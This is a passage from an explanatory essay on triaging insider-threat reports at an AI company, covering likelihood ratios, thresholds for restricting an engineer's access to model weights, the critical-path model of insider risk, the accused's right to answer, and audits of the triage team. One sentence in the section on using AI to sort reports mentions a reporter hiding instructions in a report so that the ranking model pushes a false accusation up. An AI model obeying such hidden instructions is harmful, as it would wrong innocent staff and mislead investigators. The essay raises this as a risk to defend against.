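Ratios of 0.3 and 20 would fit a log check that finds unusual access for about 71% of insiders and 3.6% of innocent staff. In the example, colleagues report about 202 people a year, including 2.4 insiders, and the check would flag about nine of them, including 1.7 insiders. If the company ran the check on all 4,000 staff, it would flag about 145 people, including 2.8 insiders. A weak report can therefore be valuable when the company can easily compare it with good logs. But the check would find nothing unusual for about 0.7 of the 2.4 reported insiders.

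These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The final figure would fall from 78% to about 47% if unusual access had a likelihood ratio of only 5, or if the company had one insider instead of four. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each one allows for the evidence already counted. If honest people with second jobs often work at odd hours and trigger access alerts, discovering the second job adds less evidence than a ratio of 15 suggests.

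### What each level justifies

If the engineer's records are normal, his 0.4% chance of being an insider is still higher than the 0.1% average for all staff. But fewer than one in 250 people in his position would be guilty, so the company has no basis for treating him differently. A National Insider Threat Task Force fact sheet says that a single indicator may mean little, and that the person may need help or training. If the researcher was mainly worried that the engineer seemed desperate for money, the company could offer him support without linking it to an accusation.

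At 19%, about four out of five people in his position are innocent, so any restriction must be reasonable for an innocent person to bear. The company might remove his direct access to the weights for two weeks while he does other work on full pay. It should save copies of the logs first, in case the change alerts him. Requiring second approval for everyone on his team would be less conspicuous. *Reducing Insider Risk*, published by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, also calls for security measures in proportion to the risk.

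If there is a 78% chance that the engineer is guilty, the company has good reason to call the police, or the FBI in the United States. They can use warrants and surveillance that an employer can't, and may want to begin before anyone interviews him. A 78% chance doesn't justify dismissing him without more evidence, because more than a fifth of people in the same position would be innocent.

A company can seek advice from the police before the probability reaches 78%. US agencies must immediately tell the FBI about any information that classified material may have gone to a foreign power, without first calculating how likely that is. An AI company that handles classified material may have similar duties.

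#### When the weights may be about to leave

Waiting for stronger evidence would be a mistake if the engineer could take the weights tonight. A temporary limit on his access is worthwhile if

p × h × L > C

where p is the chance that he is an insider, h is the chance that the limit would prevent a theft if he is one, L is the loss from a theft, and C is the cost of the limit, including the harm to an innocent person.

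Suppose a theft would cost $100 million and a two-week limit would cost $50,000. If nothing suggests that a theft is close, h might be 1%. The limit is then worthwhile only if p, the chance of guilt, is above 5%, so the report alone doesn't justify it but the 19% case does. If somebody has scheduled a full copy of the weights to an unfamiliar machine for this evening, h might be 50%, and the limit is worthwhile if p is above 0.1%.

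In the example, 0.1% is the base rate among all staff, so the company should hold a transfer like this until a second person approves it, whoever requested it and even if nobody has reported them. The scheduled copy is itself evidence and would also raise p.

Urgency doesn't justify dismissal or a public accusation. Both do much more lasting harm, so C is far higher. They also do little more to prevent the theft once the company has blocked access, and the team then has time to investigate properly.

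### The critical-path model

The way a company responds may affect whether a troubled employee becomes dangerous. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, describe how people may move towards harming their organisation over time. Their model has four elements:

- personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, a serious drinking problem or ties to a hostile group;
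- stressors, such as a bereavement, debt or a poor performance review;
- concerning behaviour, such as security violations or unreported foreign travel;
- problematic responses by the organisation, such as ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly or abruptly dismissing the person.

The risk rises as these four factors accumulate, roughly in this order. Very few employees show all four, and Shaw and Sellers think a good response can take someone off the path. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw also discusses "crime scripts", the patterns of conduct that accompany insider acts. These are the easiest part to compare with records, because an access log shows a test transfer but not an engineer's divorce.

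Most of the evidence comes from people who had already done harm. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before giving secrets to a foreign government. Without a comparison group, this figure is little help in judging a particular employee. If half of honest staff had also experienced such an event over the same period, the likelihood ratio for having had one would be less than 2. Learning of one would then raise the engineer's 1.2% probability to only about 2.2%.

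Research on insider attacks in the financial sector also supports asking colleagues for reports. In 31% of cases, other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities, and in about a fifth of all cases those people included co-workers.

The model's developers have since turned it into a risk score. In a pilot comparison whose results they called preliminary, the average score was 14.8 for people known to be trustworthy, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. Known offenders may score higher partly because they have been investigated more closely. The developers accept that the method could miss an insider who gives few signs, so investigators should not close a case because of a low score if the logs support it.

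The fourth element is the most useful for triage. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. An offender's excuse is weak evidence, but conducting an interview politely takes little effort.

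In one study, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. Some may have attacked because they were dismissed, while others may already have been dangerous beforehand. In either case, an employer should cut off all of a person's access to its systems by the time it tells them to leave.

### The accused person's right to answer

The company should let the engineer respond before it imposes any lasting penalty. It need not tell him about a report that the team closed after an hour of checking the logs, because telling him would worry him and might expose the researcher. If the evidence reaches 19%, the company should interview him once it has secured the records, unless the police ask it to wait. Google questioned Linwei Ding before searching his earlier uploads, so it had little evidence to check his answers against.

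The company should tell the engineer which records it is relying on and give him time to produce his own. Somebody who took no part in the investigation should hear any appeal. By this point the case should rest on logs the company can show him, so it can usually keep the researcher's name confidential. If her word is still the only evidence, the company shouldn't punish him, since he would be in much the same position as William Greene.

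US government interviewers often begin with a Garrity warning, named after a 1967 Supreme Court case. The task force's sample tells employees that the interview is voluntary, that they won't be disciplined solely for refusing to answer, and that prosecutors may use what they say. Private companies generally don't have to follow the rule, which restrains government employers, but they could adopt similar wording to help an innocent person understand what is at stake. Gardner and colleagues note that staff in the European Union can also ask to see personal data about them and have errors corrected, if circumstances allow.

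If the enquiry finds nothing, the company should restore the engineer's access the same day and tell everyone who knew about the restriction that the enquiry found no wrongdoing.

### Using AI to sort reports

A small team could read 200 reports a year without help. AI tools would be more useful for comparing those reports with millions of log entries, or for noticing that two colleagues described the same event. They could also separate observations from conclusions and suggest which claims the team could test. According to the task force, several mature government programmes use software to rank large volumes of information, but its guide gives no results on how well this works.

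A company has too few confirmed insiders to train a model to recognise one from a colleague's description. The model might instead rank well-written reports higher, or learn a bias against foreign staff from past cases if colleagues reported them more often. To test for this bias, the company could submit pairs of invented reports that differ only in the accused person's name or nationality, and compare the rankings. A human should also read a random sample of the reports that the model ranks lowest.

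At an AI company, an insider may understand or even maintain the model that sorts the reports. A reporter could also hide instructions in a report to make the model rank a false accusation highly. The model should therefore run on a system that only the core team controls, and it should not be able to restrict anyone's access. The task force suggests that programmes consider human review wherever a process could harm the individual.

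### Measuring whether triage works

NPSA's *PSMM Guidance Booklet*, which helps organisations assess their personnel security, includes questions about their procedures for investigating worrying behaviour. The answers can show that a company has a procedure, but it also needs to know whether the procedure works. Catches are too rare to show this, and the number of reports rises when staff become more nervous as well as when they become more observant. More useful measures include:

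- the typical and longest waits between a report and the first check;
- the share of cases that miss their deadline;
- how often two people who grade the same report separately agree;
- how many people had their access limited and later proved innocent, and for how long;
- whether the team is quicker to restrict foreign staff when the evidence is similar;
- whether people who have reported someone would do so again.

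The company can also test its investigators with invented reports. A few senior managers could arrange reports about volunteers, plant matching traces in the logs for some of them, and see whether the team finds those traces and clears the other volunteers. The company would need many such tests, because a team that handled ten out of ten correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 30 out of 30, the upper limit would be about 10%.

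Planted cases mainly test whether the team finds evidence that the company knows is there. To catch other mistakes, an independent reviewer could reopen a random sample of closed files each year, check whether the team asked the right question, and look for evidence in the accused person's favour that the team left out.
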